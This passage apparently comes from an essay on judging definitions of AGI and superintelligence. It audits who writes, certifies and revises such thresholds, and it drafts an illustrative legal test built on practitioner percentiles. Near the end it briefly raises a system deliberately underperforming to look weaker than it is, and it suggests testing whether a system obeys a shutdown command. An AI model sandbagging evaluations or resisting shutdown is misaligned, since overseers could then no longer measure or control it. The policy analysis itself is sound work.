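OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five criteria. The claim that AI already outperforms people on many tasks rates partial on the first criterion and low on most of the others, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people afterwards. There is no total score because Aguilera Briones thinks one would hide the differences the framework is meant to reveal.

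The second part, an audit with no ratings, records who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The table covers most of these questions for three of the thresholds discussed above.

| | Company safety policy | OpenAI–Microsoft clause, October 2025 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
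|---|---|---|---|
| Author | the company | the two companies | Congress, if it passes the bill |
| Material interest | the company may have to delay a product | both companies stand to gain or lose revenue | developers risk losing their products and their liberty |
| Certifier | the company, sometimes with outside evaluators | a panel of experts | presumably the new AI department, and the courts in a prosecution |
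| Reviser | the company | the two companies together | Congress |

Aguilera Briones stresses that a definition isn't false just because its author has a stake in the verdict. A company may set its own threshold sensibly because it knows its models best. But readers should want more outside checking when the same company writes, certifies and revises the definition. A national government can have the same conflict, for instance if it writes a definition to protect a favoured domestic company. Aguilera Briones therefore wants governments to be able to contest and certify imported definitions, and the public to be able to challenge the governments' own.

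The framework rates definitions by how well they support a public verdict, but other purposes call for other standards. A safety threshold should trigger early, so some false alarms may be acceptable. A forecaster may prefer a measure with a clear trend, even if nobody would use it in court. A definition may therefore rate low because it was made for a different purpose.

Aguilera Briones assigned the ratings alone, and other raters have not yet validated them. He rated only definitions that describe or measure AGI, and used only the audit to examine company safety levels and contract clauses. The audit's questions are useful even without this validation, because most have factual answers that a reader can look up.

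### A threshold rewritten

A rewrite of the sponsors' human comparison can serve as an example. A ban on superintelligence should not cover every system that matches an ordinary adult, so the rewrite sets the threshold at a high percentile of experienced practitioners. All its numbers are illustrative.

> An AI system is an artificial superintelligence if it reaches the 90th percentile of experienced practitioners on at least 80% of the tasks in the 2027 battery. The battery has 1,000 tasks, 25 from each of 40 occupations. An independent institute draws the occupations at random from the official list of those done mainly at a computer, and draws the tasks at random from work that people in them did in 2026. The institute keeps the tasks secret, and graders do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. The institute tests 100 people per occupation, drawn at random from U.S. residents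 with at least five years' full-time experience in it. They take the test at test centres between January and June 2027, after five practice tasks. They have one attempt and up to two hours per task, and may use their occupation's usual software and web search, but no generative AI. They earn $60 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The system has the same instructions, tools, time and attempts, and may cost up to $200 per task. Nobody helps it during a task. The test covers the model together with its memory and software, with safeguards off, and the institute may first spend up to 30 days and $1 million modifying the system. The ban applies if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 80%. If the interval includes 80%, the developer must suspend the system until it has taken a second battery built by the same rules. The institute certifies the result and publishes its reasons, and the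 developer or any member of the public may appeal to a court within 60 days. New editions apply only to tests that begin after their publication.

In the formula, q is the 90th percentile and r is 80%. The rewrite passes the substitution test, because "artificial superintelligence" appears only as the term being defined. It also passes the pass-or-fail test, because a machine could fail with 60% or pass with 95%. Two assessors could still disagree about how to grade a piece of writing, and the institute would have to measure that disagreement.

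The decision rule deliberately has no floor for individual occupations. A developer that wants to advertise AGI has a reason to fix its system's weaknesses, but if the rule required success in every occupation, a developer could escape a ban by leaving its system unable to do one of them. The 80% share already guarantees breadth, because each occupation supplies 2.5% of the tasks and a system therefore needs successes in at least 32 occupations to reach it.

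The 30 days of modification replace the bill's phrase "can easily be modified". They also make it harder for a developer to present a system as weaker than it is, though the institute might still underrate a system that deliberately underperforms.

Testing the people would cost about $12 million before bonuses (4,000 people × 50 hours × $60). With a sample of 100, the standard error in locating the 90th percentile is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points, so the score the institute uses will usually fall between the 84th and 96th percentiles of all practitioners. The system's result is also uncertain by about 2.5 points because of the choice of tasks. A system that succeeds on 82% of the tasks would have to take the second battery, while one that succeeds on 85% would probably fall under the ban.

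Sponsors could reasonably prefer the 99th percentile, or 60% of the tasks. They might also decide that the battery is the wrong test, because it measures how well a system does people's jobs and they were worried about losing control of it. They would then need a different test, such as one that measures how often a system obeys a command to shut down.
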